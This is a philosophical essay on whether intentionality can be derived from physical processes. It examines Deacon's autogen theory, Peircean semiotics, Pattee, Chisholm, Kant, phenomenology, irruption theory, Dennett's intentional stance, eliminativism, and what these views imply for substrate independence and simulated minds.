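Reviewing Deacon's book in the *New York Review of Books*, Colin McGinn complained that self-organisation does not explain the subjective character of experience. Deacon replied in a published letter that the book begins by arguing that existing theories of self-organisation cannot explain life, let alone mind. He said his own explanation relies on end-directed processes, which, unlike whirlpools and snow crystals, can repair and reproduce themselves. McGinn answered that adding end-directedness does not help, because if it were enough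 for experience, liver cells and amoebas would be conscious. He also observed that Deacon promised only "hints about mental experience" in the letter, which is less than McGinn thought the book had claimed.

McGinn's objection is a good one, but it shows that the derivation stops too early, not that it is circular. McGinn even approved of the long middle chapters, where Deacon discusses the physics of life. The objection also concerns experience rather than aboutness. A parallel argument about content would be that if having ends were enough for content, liver cells would have states that are true or false. That is less obviously absurd, and Sims accepts something similar for yeast. McGinn's objection would apply fully to content only if nothing could have content without having experiences, as some philosophers believe.

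### A dilemma about vocabulary

The charge does not depend on what Deacon writes about emotion or consciousness. If a theorist describes the autogen only as catalysts, substrates and a shell, nothing in the description seems to imply that any part of it is about anything. If the theorist adds that the autogen has a self, that repair benefits it, or that it remembers its form, these words in their ordinary senses imply aboutness or something close to it. So either the conclusion that the autogen has intentionality does not follow, or the theorist has assumed it.

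The vocabulary of *How Molecules Became Signs* changes partway through. Deacon sets out to assume only known physics and chemistry, and for several pages he describes little more than molecules that react, drift and stick together. He then lists five properties of the whole system, the autogen: individuation, autonomy, recursive self-maintenance, normativity and interpretive competence. By normativity he means that the autogen is disposed to produce certain results but can fail. This is compatible with chemistry, but a damp match also fits the definition, since it is disposed to light and can fail. By interpretive competence he means the ability to "re-present" the conditions of its own existence in new material.

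The hyphen in "re-presentation" is meant to exclude any psychological meaning. But in the next few paragraphs, the autogen "interprets" the difference between self and non-self, and damage becomes "a sign of non self". Presenting a form again in new material implies neither interpretation nor signs, since even a wave does that.

### Rewriting a passage without purposive words

A simple test is to remove the suspect words and see what goes with them. Near the end of their 2023 paper, Deacon and García-Valdecasas write that the closed autogen has the potential to "remember" its "self-description" and transfer it to new molecules. They add that it "acts on its own behalf" when its unity is at risk, and that its target has "intrinsic value" for it. In chemical terms, the passage might read as follows:

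If a shell breaks where there is enough substrate, the catalysts inside produce more of each other and more shell molecules, until new shells close around some of the catalysts. The new particles contain the same kinds of molecule as the old one, even if few of the original molecules remain. If the old particle had picked up another kind of molecule that its reactions also produce, the new particles are likely to contain that kind too. Particles that re-form more reliably become more common.

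This version still predicts that autogens will repair themselves, multiply and evolve, and still explains why a given catalyst is present. It covers only systems with shells and catalysts, but one can restore the original's generality without purposive words by saying that each of two processes supplies conditions the other needs and keeps the other from running to completion. The new version drops only the claims that re-forming is good for the autogen and that its structure describes something, neither of which helped to explain what an autogen does.

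Deacon comes close to accepting this in *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System*, his response to sixteen commentaries. He says there is little dispute about how an autogen would behave, whether or not one is willing to call its properties "semiotic" (involving signs). He also criticises people who project their own descriptions onto molecules, such as John Stewart, who wrote that RNA "acts in its own interests". But if an autogen really does act on its own behalf, it is hard to see why saying the same of RNA is a projection. Deacon would answer that RNA does very little without a cell, whereas an autogen produces the conditions for its own rebuilding. This difference is real, but the chemical description already includes it.

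Another response is to allow the suspect vocabulary from the start. Tom Froese, one of the commentators, finds Deacon's naturalism too narrow and thinks that "the subjective side of life" can make a difference in its own right. Deacon replies that one should first try to explain signs by well-known chemistry and physics, and consider subjective factors only if that proves impossible. Otherwise, he fears, terms such as "cell signaling" will remain metaphors. This order is sensible for anyone attempting a derivation. Froese's approach may be correct, but it would assume part of what the derivation was meant to explain.

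The rewriting test cannot show that a system has no content. If human bodies obey the laws of chemistry, a long enough chemical description could also predict what people do without mentioning beliefs, but it would not follow that people have none. Suppose one person reads in the newspaper that the harbour has frozen and another sees the ice from a window. Both leave their boats at home, warn their friends and look for their skates. The chemistry differs between them, and a purely chemical description would not capture the shared belief that explains why they act alike. A basic autogen responds to every kind of damage in the same way, so we have no comparable pattern to explain by saying that it remembers or interprets.

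### Signs and interpreters

Deacon takes the idea of interpretation from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Biosemiotics and Peirce* identifies him as the main source of the concept of a sign used by biosemioticians, who study signs in living things. For Peirce, a sign always relates three things. The representamen is the mark or event that serves as the sign, the object is what it stands for, and the interpretant is the effect through which the representamen comes to stand for that object. If smoke from a kitchen makes someone think of a fire, the smoke is the representamen, the fire is the object and the thought is the interpretant. The smoke's properties do not determine what it is a sign of. As Deacon points out, a portrait usually stands for its sitter, but an art critic may take its style as a sign of who painted it.

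This is a good reason to deny that a molecule's structure makes it about anything, but it risks an infinite regress. The thought of a fire is itself about something, and explaining it by a further thought only postpones the problem. The explanation must eventually reach an interpreter that does not already understand anything. Deacon accepts this and proposes the more sensitive autogen, whose shell weakens as substrate molecules bind to it. In Peirce's terms, this weakening is the representamen, and the suitability of the surroundings is an object. Deacon finds counterparts for Peirce's several kinds of interpretant in the autogen's readiness to become active, the work of rebuilding, and its general tendency to regenerate.

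These labels fit too many things. When a mouse steps on a trap, one could call the pressure on the plate a representamen, the snap an interpretant and the mouse an object, but nobody supposes the trap understands anything. Deacon could reply that a trap does not rebuild itself and so has nothing at stake. In his response to the commentaries, he says that a breach in the shell represents possible extinction to the autogen, because the rebuilding counters that threat. But a response can counter a threat without representing it, as a blood clot does when it helps prevent death from bleeding.

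Ruth Millikan, another commentator, asked for a short explanation in everyday terms of what Deacon means by an interpretant. Deacon concedes that an account of the most basic level cannot fully explain interpretation in minds, and that many levels must have evolved in between. He still expects the lowest level to help explain the highest. It may, but if the lowest level has only a stake and a response, one of the later levels has to introduce truth and falsity.

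### How a molecule becomes a message

Half a century before Deacon's paper, the physicist Howard Pattee argued in *How Does a Molecule Become a Message?* (1969) that no molecule is a message by itself. Even the simplest message, "turn on", means nothing unless it comes from somewhere and turns something on. Many theories of the origin of life begin with a self-copying molecule in a lifeless ocean that eventually carries a meaningful message. Pattee objects that they never explain what would read the message. In his view, a molecule becomes a message only within a larger system of constraints, which he calls a language.

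Pattee (2001), in *The Physics of Symbols*, describes an "epistemic cut" between symbols and the physical processes they control. A gene's sequence stays the same however fast the cell reads it, and many different sequences have nearly the same energy, so energy alone does not determine which sequence occurs. Pattee concludes that such symbols obey the laws of physics but cannot be derived from those laws.

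This does not rule out a derivation of aboutness, which may use particular facts as well as the laws of physics. Those laws determine the course of the Danube, for example, only in combination with facts about rain, rock and the shape of the land. Pattee adds that describing a gene requires the concept of a constraint as well as that of a law. But pipes and river banks are constraints too, so this concept does not presuppose aboutness, although calling the constraint a symbol may do so.

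In a living cell, the symbols and the machinery that reads them form a loop, because ribosomes build proteins according to genetic sequences and some of those proteins become parts of new ribosomes. *Closing the Loop* (2024) calls this semantic closure and defines it as the mechanism by which symbols construct and interpret the contexts in which they function. A newsletter article, Extended Brain's *Matter That Reads Itself*, gives the example of a stretch of RNA that is a message when a ribosome reads it and a nutrient when an enzyme digests it. The loop explains how a cell can manage without an outside reader, but "reads" here can simply mean that the ribosome joins amino acids in an order that depends on the RNA.

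Pattee later denied that anything interprets the sequence during folding. Once the cell has assembled a protein chain, the chain folds according to physical law, which in Pattee's words leaves "no freedom or need for an interpreter". Deacon answers that wherever interpretation begins, one must still explain how molecules come to be about anything. Pattee describes folding better than Deacon does, but if physical law is enough to explain what a sequence does, Pattee must also justify calling it a symbol.

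Biosemioticians have raised this difficulty themselves. In *Life and Reference*, Jesper Hoffmeyer complains that Pattee offers little more than natural selection to explain how physical constraints became controls that work by signs. Yet elsewhere Hoffmeyer pushed the question of origins back to a "threshold zone", with signs existing only above it.

Sherman (2024), who has worked with Deacon for 26 years, criticises that choice in *Biosemiotics’ greatest potential contribution to biology*. Sherman argues that biosemioticians often give biological mechanisms names from the study of signs without explaining how signs arise. For example, Alexei Sharov and Morten Tønnessen set out to explain signs in natural terms, but begin with differences that matter to "some agent" and with pathways that evolved "for the purpose of supporting certain functions". Sharov told Sherman in an email that grounding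 purposes in physics is "simply not possible and not needed".

Sharov's position is consistent, but it abandons the derivation. Sherman wants to complete it and suggests that a living interpreter depends on a constraint that channels energy into the work of regenerating that same constraint. This suggestion contains no words that imply purpose, but Sherman also describes organisms as making "functional interpretive effort". The suggestion does not explain why regenerating a constraint counts as effort, or what the organism is interpreting.

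Code biology, a neighbouring field, has tried to do without biosemiotics. According to *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation*, code biology's criticisms of biosemiotics are reasonable, but without biosemiotics the field has trouble explaining where the norms of biological codes come from. The paper proposes a compromise based on Deacon's autogen. This requires the autogen to have norms of its own, which chemistry supports only in a thin sense.

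### Identities, gradual origins and causal loops

A description may include aboutness without ever mentioning it, although the dilemma assumes otherwise. Fodor, while arguing against emergence, says that an army is just its soldiers taken together. Someone who recorded everything the soldiers did, without using the word "army", would still have described the army. Similarly, if being about sugar is a certain kind of organisation, a full description of that organisation includes the aboutness, even if a reader cannot tell.

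Such an identity need not follow from the meanings of the words, just as the identity of water with H₂O does not. Sherman compares biologists' current talk of information flowing through cells to the old theory that heat was a fluid called caloric. The theory that heat is molecular motion explained what the caloric theory could not, such as why boring a cannon keeps producing heat for as long as the drill turns.

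The appeal to identity answers the logical charge well, but the proposed identity needs evidence. Identifying a bacterium's benefit with the upkeep of its organisation at least explains why poison is bad for it. Deacon's claim that the molecules bound to an autogen's shell are about its surroundings explains little so far, because a chemist who rejected it could still understand everything the autogen does.

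Gradual change can produce something new without a first case, so the regress of interpreters may not require a first interpreter that came from nowhere. French developed from Latin, though no Latin-speaking mother raised a French-speaking child. Pattee likewise holds that levels of control in biology are always blurred at their origin, and that rules improve functions that already exist. Traffic lights, for instance, help people drive more effectively but do not account for how they drive. Because the drivers already have somewhere to go, this example shows how rules can refine purposes but does not explain how purposes arise.

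The mathematician John von Neumann gave a reason to doubt that the process could start. He designed a self-copying machine that could evolve, and concluded that any such machine must be so complex that its spontaneous origin was inconceivable. Pattee responds that researchers should not begin by designing machines for a well-defined function. He cites simulations in which Stuart Kauffman connected switches at random and gave each a randomly chosen rule. When each switch had only two or three inputs, the network settled into short cycles and returned to the same cycle after one switch was briefly in the wrong state.

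Pattee suggests that chemical networks on the early Earth might have behaved similarly, and that the chain molecules they produced would be a "record" of the cycles. The simulations support the idea that stable organisation can appear before anything has a function. But unless something in the network depended on these chains, they would be records only to an outside observer, as tree rings are.

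A gradual account of aboutness also has to specify what increases by degrees, just as historians of French can list the sounds and endings that changed. At least two things are plausible candidates: the number of different activities that a single inner state guides, and the system's ability to change that state when those activities fail. Both can grow from nothing in small steps, and both can be described without mentioning content. The claim that enough of them amounts to content would be another proposed identity, with more to explain in an animal than in an autogen.

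An account of the causal loops in these theories need not be circular, just as an account of a candle flame isn't. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) contrasts two views of such loops. On the first, a living system's operations maintain and modify the organisation that produces those operations. On the second, the system represents itself. Only someone who starts from the second view presupposes aboutness, and they do so by using the word "represents", not by describing a loop.

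### The steps that the charge affects

The charge of circularity does not undermine the step from chemistry to ends, since the autogen's tendency to rebuild itself can be described without any purposive words. It does not undermine thin norms either. Emmeche (2000), in *Closure, Function, Emergence, Semiosis and Life*, asks whether central concepts of biology such as closure and function have hidden connections. Deriving one from the other would explain nothing if they were the same idea, but the beaker of three catalysts suggests that they are different, since it appears to have closure of constraints although its catalysts seem to have no functions.

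The charge of circularity weakens the claims that persisting is good for a system and that its states can be true or false, at least where Deacon supports them with words such as "value", "remember" and "interpret". Bickhard is less vulnerable because he defines presuppositions in physical terms, but he still needs a reason to call them false. In the mathematical theories, the problem comes less from the vocabulary than from the scientist deciding what counts as surviving or stipulating what an internal state encodes. Any of these theorists could defend the disputed claim as an identity, but would then have to show that it explains something the physical description does not.

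## Whether any explanation must start from a being that already understands

Even if a theorist derived intentionality from physics without using any term that presupposes it, only someone who already had thoughts could write or follow the derivation. Some philosophers conclude that science cannot treat intentionality as just another product of nature, because every explanation already depends on it.

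Aristotle distinguished what comes first in our learning about a thing from what comes first in nature. Palaeontologists learned about dinosaurs from fossils, which formed after the dinosaurs died. Likewise, any explanation of understanding may have to start from a being that already understands, even if understanding appeared late in the Earth's history. The arguments for starting from such a being differ enough to need separate tests.

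### Chisholm's failed translations

In *Perceiving*, Chisholm turns Brentano's thesis into a claim about language. He claims that we can describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences, which he identifies by three tests. To describe believing or wanting, we need either intentional sentences or special terms that we never need for physical things. He mentions special terms because someone could otherwise avoid intentional sentences by inventing such terms. Instead of saying that a hunter takes something to be a deer, one could say that the hunter's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence is not intentional by his tests, but it explains nothing.

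One way to try to refute Chisholm is to define belief by what people are disposed to say. Rudolf Carnap once proposed that a word's meaning for a speaker is roughly the condition an object must meet before the speaker will apply the word to it. But if Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog, he will call it "Hund", so the fox meets the condition for that word. Counting only what usually happens doesn't help, because if Karl has met just one fox in his life and took it for a dog, the fox fails the condition for his word "Fuchs". The definition works if it mentions what Karl believes the animal to be, but then using it to define belief would be circular. Causal theories of content face the same difficulty when someone misidentifies a horse on a dark night.

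Another approach suggests that when a dog has learned to respond to a dinner bell, the bell is a sign of food because it affects the dog as food would. The difficulty is in specifying how similar the effects must be. Any two stimuli have some effect in common, such as activity in the nerves, so if a slight similarity were enough, every stimulus would be a sign of every other. If all the effects had to be the same, the bell would be a sign of food only if the dog ate it.

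Chisholm thinks expectation offers the best hope of defining an intentional state without using intentional words. To expect an event might be to have a bodily state that the event would satisfy and its absence would upset. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. If he meets her but takes her for someone else, his state is not satisfied, though meeting a stranger he takes for her would satisfy it. The definition therefore has to mention whom Jones takes people to be, and "takes" is an intentional word.

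Bickhard's theory resembles this definition but replaces Jones's satisfaction with the upkeep of an organism. What a bacterium takes to be there does not affect whether swimming on will feed it, so the case of the aunt is not a counterexample. But the case suggests why the theory is hard to extend to people, since Jones will survive whether or not he finds his aunt. Chisholm claims only "some justification" for Brentano's thesis until someone succeeds, and allows that one might describe the simple expectations of infants and animals without intentional words.

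Even if translation always fails, the question of origins stays open, because water can be identical to H₂O without either term translating the other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* sums up the hope of finding such an identity with Fodor's remark that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else". The way we report a state can also be a poor guide to the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of seeing the French writer Romain Gary, who also used the name Ajar. Anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not they knew it, so either name can replace the other in the report, even though seeing seems to be directed at something.

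Chisholm later argued in *The Primacy of the Intentional* that we should explain what words refer to in terms of the intentionality of thought. His view conflicts with Hutto and Myin's view that content that can be true or false arrived with language. But his view only puts thought before language, so thought could still have a physical origin.

### Kant on judging organisms

Kant's argument concerns what human beings can understand about living things. As Nahas explains in *Organisms as Agents* (2025), Kant thought that organisms, like artefacts, have an intricate order that matter alone would be very unlikely to produce. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and each of their parts is both a means and an end for the others. In a tree, for example, the leaves feed the trunk, which carries water to them.

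One can reconstruct Kant's argument in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) as follows. People understand a complex thing by working up from its parts to the whole. But in an organism, the parts depend on the whole. We can make sense of a whole that determines its parts only by thinking of a plan, as when a watchmaker has the watch in mind before making the wheels. We must therefore judge organisms as if they had purposes. Kant calls this principle regulative, meaning that it guides our inquiries without establishing that purposes really operate in nature. A different kind of mind, able to grasp the whole and its parts at once, might not need this principle.

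Kant meant this only as a claim about knowledge, since he thought we could not know whether organisms are products of purpose. His view is still a problem for Deacon's project, because he thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by laws that involve no intention. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel later said Darwin was that Newton.

The step about plans is weak because closure of constraints describes parts that depend on a whole without anyone having the whole in mind. Ordinary causes can account for this dependence because it extends over time. Many people will still find it natural to think of a cell as having purposes, but they no longer have to do so to understand how its parts and the whole depend on each other.

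Nahas draws on a different argument, from continental philosophers of the mid-twentieth century. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed explaining purposive behaviour by negative feedback, in which a machine corrects its own errors. Their critics answered that a goal must belong to an agent. The goal of a homing torpedo belongs to the people who launch it, so a theory that models organisms on torpedoes presupposes agents. This argument is persuasive against theories based on artefacts, but an autogen would have no designer or user. Nahas defines an agent as a system that pursues a particular way of life, and it is still reasonable to ask how the first such systems arose.

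### Experience and the history of temperature

Edmund Husserl, who studied under Brentano, made the thesis much more general. Physics consists of meaningful claims that people accept on evidence, and both meaning and evidence involve someone's experience of an object. Physics therefore presupposes intentional experience, and Husserl concluded that it could not fully explain that experience. In *The Crisis of European Sciences*, written in the 1930s, he complained that scientists since Galileo had mistaken a mathematical picture of the world for the world itself and forgotten the everyday experience from which they drew it.

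*The Blind Spot* (2024), by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson, applies this complaint to science today. One of its examples is temperature. People began with feelings of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids expand as they warm, built thermometers, chose fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water, and eventually defined temperature without mentioning sensation. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson accept the physics, but object to treating the abstract quantity as what is really there and the feeling as a by-product. They argue that a picture of nature should not omit experience, since all the evidence for the picture comes through experience.

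The history of temperature is good evidence for a claim about knowing, but not for a similar claim about nature, because the oil in a heated pan has a temperature whether or not anyone feels it. People have even used thermometers to correct the sensations they started from. For example, the same lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice water and cool to one that has been in hot water.

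A phenomenologist can answer that intentionality is a special case, because physicists might have discovered temperature without feeling warmth, but nobody could discover anything without having thoughts about it. This is true, but something a person needs in order to give an explanation is not necessarily a premise of the explanation. Linguists use language to explain how language began, but the fact that they use it is not one of their premises. It is a fact about linguists now, so it would not help explain how the first speakers began to speak.

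The phenomenological argument establishes some limits on a physical account of understanding. Such an account could not convey what understanding is to someone who had none. Nor could it prove to a sceptic that human understanding is reliable, because the proof would rely on that understanding. A derivation of intentionality does not have to do either. An idealist who holds that the physical world itself depends on consciousness, and therefore that matter could not have come first, would have to reinterpret the geological evidence of a time before life. The fact that geologists must think in order to study this evidence is not a good enough reason to reinterpret it.

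### Whether only life can know life

Hans Jonas gave the argument a biological form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He imagined a God who was a perfect mathematician but had no body. Looking at an organism, this God would see matter passing through a fairly stable pattern, as water passes through a wave, and would have no reason to regard the pattern as an individual with needs. Jonas concluded that "life can be known only by life". People can recognise organisms as individuals with needs, he thought, because they are organisms themselves and know hunger and danger from the inside.

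Thompson adopts this in *Mind in Life* (2007) as a claim about what makes knowledge of living things possible. Jonas also made a claim about the organisms themselves, that each has an early form of concern for its own survival. The claim about knowledge does not support this second claim. Similarly, people may need their own experience of effort to form the idea of a force, but it does not follow that magnets make an effort.

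Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, object that Jonas projects the structure of human experience onto all life. Their target is enactivism, which Thompson and Varela helped to found and which traces cognition to an organism's own activity in its surroundings. They argue that science does not allow unexplained purposes in nature, and that Jonas himself understood his starting point to be incompatible with this rule. Enactivists must therefore either stop drawing conclusions about bacteria from human experience or describe a kind of science that could allow such conclusions. They recommend returning to Maturana, whose theory of self-production has no place for purposes.

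One reply, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position is open to the same charge. Another, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, argues that enactivists do try to give their claims about purpose a rigorous scientific justification. Both replies have some force. All scientific concepts are human ones, and human experience is a legitimate source of hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need testing. If a dog looks thirsty, we can test this by offering it water or seeing whether it will learn something new to get some. It is much harder to think of an observation that would distinguish a bacterium's concern for its survival from the chemical regulation that keeps it alive.

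Jonas also underestimated his mathematical God, who could tell a cell from a wave by working out which constraints in the cell maintain which others. Identifying the individual that will die without food does not require having a body, though knowing what it is like to be hungry might.

### Looking for purposes in noise

Froese, who told Deacon that the subjective side of life can make a difference in its own right, has since tried to say how to detect that difference. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami consider Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. They argue that if a process in Sid's brain is enough to make him climb, his wanting to climb is superfluous. They propose a "participation criterion", which requires that purposeful behaviour differ measurably, at least in principle, from behaviour without a purpose, in a way that physiology does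 not already explain.

The autogen fails this test because its chemistry determines everything it does, whether or not we regard it as having a goal. Froese and colleagues also object that an autogen, unlike an organism, cannot adjust how fast it uses energy.

Froese and colleagues base irruption theory on the axiom that an agent's motivations, as such, affect the body. They also claim that nobody can measure how. To make these claims consistent, they assume that the body's physical state does not fully determine behaviour. The influence of a purpose would therefore look from outside like noise, a burst of unpredictability with no traceable physical source. A delicately balanced organism could amplify this noise, and its existing constraints would shape the result into suitable behaviour.

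The theory thus predicts that an organism's internal processes become less predictable when it acts for an end. An earlier version of the paper, *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, also predicted faster entropy production. Unpredictability and entropy production can come apart, however. Imagine a marker that moves around a ring of three squares, taking each step clockwise with probability p and anticlockwise otherwise. Its entropy rate, which measures how hard the next step is to predict, is

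h = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Its entropy production per step, which measures how easily one could tell a film of the marker from the same film in reverse, is

σ = (2p − 1) log₂[p / (1 − p)].

If p is 0.5, h is at its maximum of 1 bit and σ is zero. If p is 0.9, h falls to about 0.47 bits and σ rises to about 2.5, so the marker is more predictable and further from equilibrium.

Froese and colleagues report no measurements of their own. They cite research that links cognition to "broken detailed balance" in the brain, meaning that some changes between brain states happen more often in one direction than the other. This is evidence about entropy production, but it need not mean that the brain has become less predictable, as the marker illustrates. The link would also be unsurprising if mental work simply involved more organised activity among nerve cells. A proper test would compare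 actions that differ in purpose but not in effort.

Such a test would be difficult because investigators would have to separate the entropy one action produces from what the rest of the body produces. Froese and colleagues acknowledge this and call their thermodynamic application speculative. In the later version, they suggest that irruptions might slow the release of energy, so it is unclear which result would count against the theory.

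Even a clear result might not explain purposive behaviour. The noise in Sid's brain contains no information about the top of the hill. He climbs instead of wandering because his body channels the noise in a particular way, through the same constraints that the theory was meant to supplement. The criterion also assumes that a purpose must add something to the physical process. If Sid's wanting to climb is a process in his brain, it does whatever that process does. Froese and colleagues regard this identification as one step away from denying that purposes exist. But physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the motion of its molecules, and they still accept that hot gas can burn us.

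### Quine and Dennett on belief

Quine also thought Chisholm's translations impossible, and took this as a reason to leave beliefs out of his scientific description of the ultimate structure of reality, though he saw nothing wrong with everyday talk of them. When we repeat someone's exact words, we report a physical event, much as we might report a bird call. When we report what someone believes, we imagine ourselves in that person's state of mind and say what would be natural for us there. We do this even when we report what a mouse believes. How closely the imagined state must match the real one depends on why we are making the report, and Quine thought there was often no saying whether the report was true.

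This view is plausible for the frog, whose state could be about flies, food or small dark things, but less so for people. Some people are definitely tall, even though tallness has no exact standard. Similarly, if Jones says that his aunt is coming, walks to the station and searches the platform, he expects her, even if nobody can say precisely how he thinks of her.

As beim Graben explains in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2018), an observer can predict what a chess computer will do by applying the laws of physics to its parts or by working through its program. It is often easier to treat the computer as a rational opponent that knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and holds that a system is a true believer if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour.

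Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything that happens on Wall Street by tracking particles, without thinking of anyone as having beliefs. He argues that they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that only the intentional stance reveals. A broker can sell the same shares by telephone, by letter or with a nod to a colleague, and these events have little in common physically.

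On Dennett's account, a system can have beliefs before anyone takes the intentional stance towards it, because it need only be predictable from that stance, just as a mountain can be climbable before there are climbers. This answers the objection that the stance cannot explain the first believers because taking a stance is already an intentional act. The more serious problem is deciding how well the stance has to work before a system counts as having beliefs. For example, one could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there.

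### Swimmers made of nickel

One possible answer is that the stance is useful only for certain physical systems, which beim Graben tries to identify using thermodynamics. His main example comes from experiments by Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson at Argonne National Laboratory. They floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, which assembled into a snake that pumped water out at both ends. When one pump became stronger than the other, or a plastic bead stuck to one end, the snake swam about, collected loose spheres, grew and sped up. It looked like a hungry predator, although magnetism and fluid dynamics completely explain its behaviour.

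On beim Graben's account, the intentional stance is useful only if a system is far from equilibrium. The only wish one could attribute to a lectern or a frictionless pendulum is to carry on as before, and attributing it adds no useful prediction. The system must also have more than one way to reduce the gradient that drives it and use the most efficient one available, which beim Graben counts as behaving rationally. The swimmers meet these conditions, and so does heated oil when it switches from conduction to convection.

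The efficiency requirement relies on restating the second law as the claim that driven systems use every available means to counter a gradient. Like the maximum entropy production principle, this claim is doubtful as a general law. The conditions are also too broad, because convecting oil meets them. Anyone who knows the Rayleigh number can predict when convection will start, and gains nothing by adding that the oil wants to get rid of heat.

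Beim Graben requires more of true believers, who must be able to take the intentional stance towards themselves and towards anyone who takes it towards them, so that the attribution of beliefs stays the same when observers change places. This would exclude newborn babies and probably most animals. It also means that the account doesn't derive intentionality, because anything that attributes beliefs to others already has thoughts about them. He acknowledges that every level of his account has an observer who chooses which details of a system matter, and concludes that "true believers are real observers". He may well have described which physical systems are worth treating as believers, but he assumes that there are already people to treat them that way.

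### Whether aboutness is an illusion

Villalobos and Ward accuse Jonas of projecting human purposes onto bacteria. R. Scott Bakker, a fantasy novelist who also writes about the philosophy of mind, thinks humans make the same mistake about themselves. His *From Scripture to Fantasy* (2017) argues that science exposed religious pictures of the universe as projections of human features, and is now likely to do the same to traditional ideas of the soul.

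In *Discontinuity Thesis*, Bakker (2014) sets out to explain why intentional phenomena seem to stand outside the ordinary order of causes. His explanation is that people have almost no access to the mechanisms of their brains. When they reflect on a thought, they notice the thought and its object but none of the physical steps between them, so the thought seems to reach its object by non-physical means. In a passage quoted in Footnotes2Plato's *Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013), he says that intentional relations are ways in which "our brain naturally mischaracterizes its own activity".

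Deacon says that when we try to explain purposes and meanings physically, we find only absence. In *Incomplete Cognition*, Bakker gives the eliminativist reply that this absence is a gap in what people can learn by reflection, which Deacon has mistaken for a feature of nature.

Rosenberg (2015) defends a similar position in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*. He argues that attributing content is basically a rule of thumb for predicting what higher vertebrates will do, and that people have the illusion that thoughts are about things because they have the same illusion about language.

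But "mischaracterize" and "illusion" are intentional words, since to mischaracterise something is to represent it falsely. Footnotes2Plato answers Bakker with Alfred North Whitehead's remark about scientists "animated by the purpose of proving that they are purposeless". Eliminativists can reply that they are only borrowing their opponents' vocabulary until a better one exists. Using it would then not refute them, just as being alive does not refute someone who denies that living things contain a vital spirit. This reply is fair if eliminativists can state their theory without the borrowed words.

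The rewriting test from the discussion of the autogen also applies to Bakker's claim. Without the word "mischaracterizes", the claim is roughly that what people say about their own minds varies very little with the details of what their neurons are doing. That is plausible, and psychologists can test it, but it does not imply that nothing is about anything. Jones's explanation that he went to the station to meet his aunt mentions none of the neurons involved, yet it may still be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativists must also explain artefacts without mentioning anyone's intentions, and it is hard to see how they could do so for the station.

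Bakker's suspicion is more damaging to Deacon's claim that absences have causal power. If people would fail to find meaning among physical causes simply because they cannot observe their own brains, that failure is poor evidence that absences cause anything.

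## What follows for theories of mind meant to hold in any material

An octopus can learn to open a jar, although its nervous system is organised very differently from a human one. Philosophers who want a theory of mind to cover octopuses, and perhaps machines, often accept substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. Thermodynamic theories of aboutness conflict with this view only in part. A self-maintaining organisation could exist in many materials, but a computer that only simulates one could lack it.

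### Material, computation and simulation

Discussions of substrate independence often combine three claims. Multiple realisability is the claim that systems made of different materials can have the same kinds of mental state. Computational functionalism is the claim that running the right computation is enough to have those states. People who hope to survive death by uploading their minds also rely on the third claim, that a good enough simulation of a mind is a mind.

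A capacity can exist in many materials without being computational. Wings can be made of feathers, skin or aluminium, but calculating the lift on a wing does not produce lift. This counts against the argument from multiple realisability that Hilary Putnam made for computational functionalism in the 1960s. As Bishop and Nasuto (2026) recount in *From Maps to Metabolism*, Putnam observed that different hardware can carry out the same computation and that different species can share psychological states. He thought the best explanation of both facts was that psychological states are computational.

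Computational functionalism also does not imply that every simulation of a mind is a mind. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, say that one system simulates another when an observer interprets its states as standing for the other's, as when meteorologists read certain numbers as wind speeds. To implement a computation, a system must also go through the right changes of state for every relevant input. A program that looked up a person's replies in an enormous table could simulate their conversation without carrying out their brain's computations.

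Deacon's theory of ends fits multiple realisability but not the claim about simulation. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call the autogen's organisation "multiply realizable" because many kinds of molecule might form two processes that preserve each other. Whatever the molecules are, they have to do physical work to rebuild the system after damage. A program can calculate that the catalysts from a broken shell multiply and form a new one, but this builds no shell in the computer, and the computer would be unharmed if the program calculated instead that the catalysts drifted away. On this theory, a simulated autogen therefore has no end of its own. It also lacks the thin norms of self-maintenance, because the program's constraints do not produce one another.

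Computers may still have states with content. To rule this out, a theorist would have to show that content requires self-maintenance. Deacon and Bickhard both believe that it does, but their examples could at most show that self-maintenance is enough for content, and the sweetener case casts doubt even on that. Consciousness is a further question. Deacon and García-Valdecasas say that the autogen lacks "any semblance of subjectivity", so someone could accept their whole account of ends and still think consciousness is computational.

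### A simulated bacterium, a robot and a synthetic cell

In a hypothetical laboratory, a laptop program simulates every molecule of a bacterium swimming through sugar. A small robot nearby has a 50 watt-hour battery and uses 10 watts, so it has five hours to find its charger. Chemists there have also made a synthetic cell from molecules unknown in nature. It builds its own membrane, catalysts, receptors and motors, and swims towards its fuel.

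The synthetic cell is the easiest case for theories of self-maintenance. Its constraints maintain one another, and it will fall apart if it stops working, so it has ends and thin norms to the same extent as an ordinary bacterium. Bickhard would also say that its swimming presupposes fuel ahead. Selection-based theories of content, however, imply that the first such cell has no states with content because, like Swampman, it has no ancestors. Its descendants could acquire such states after generations of selection.

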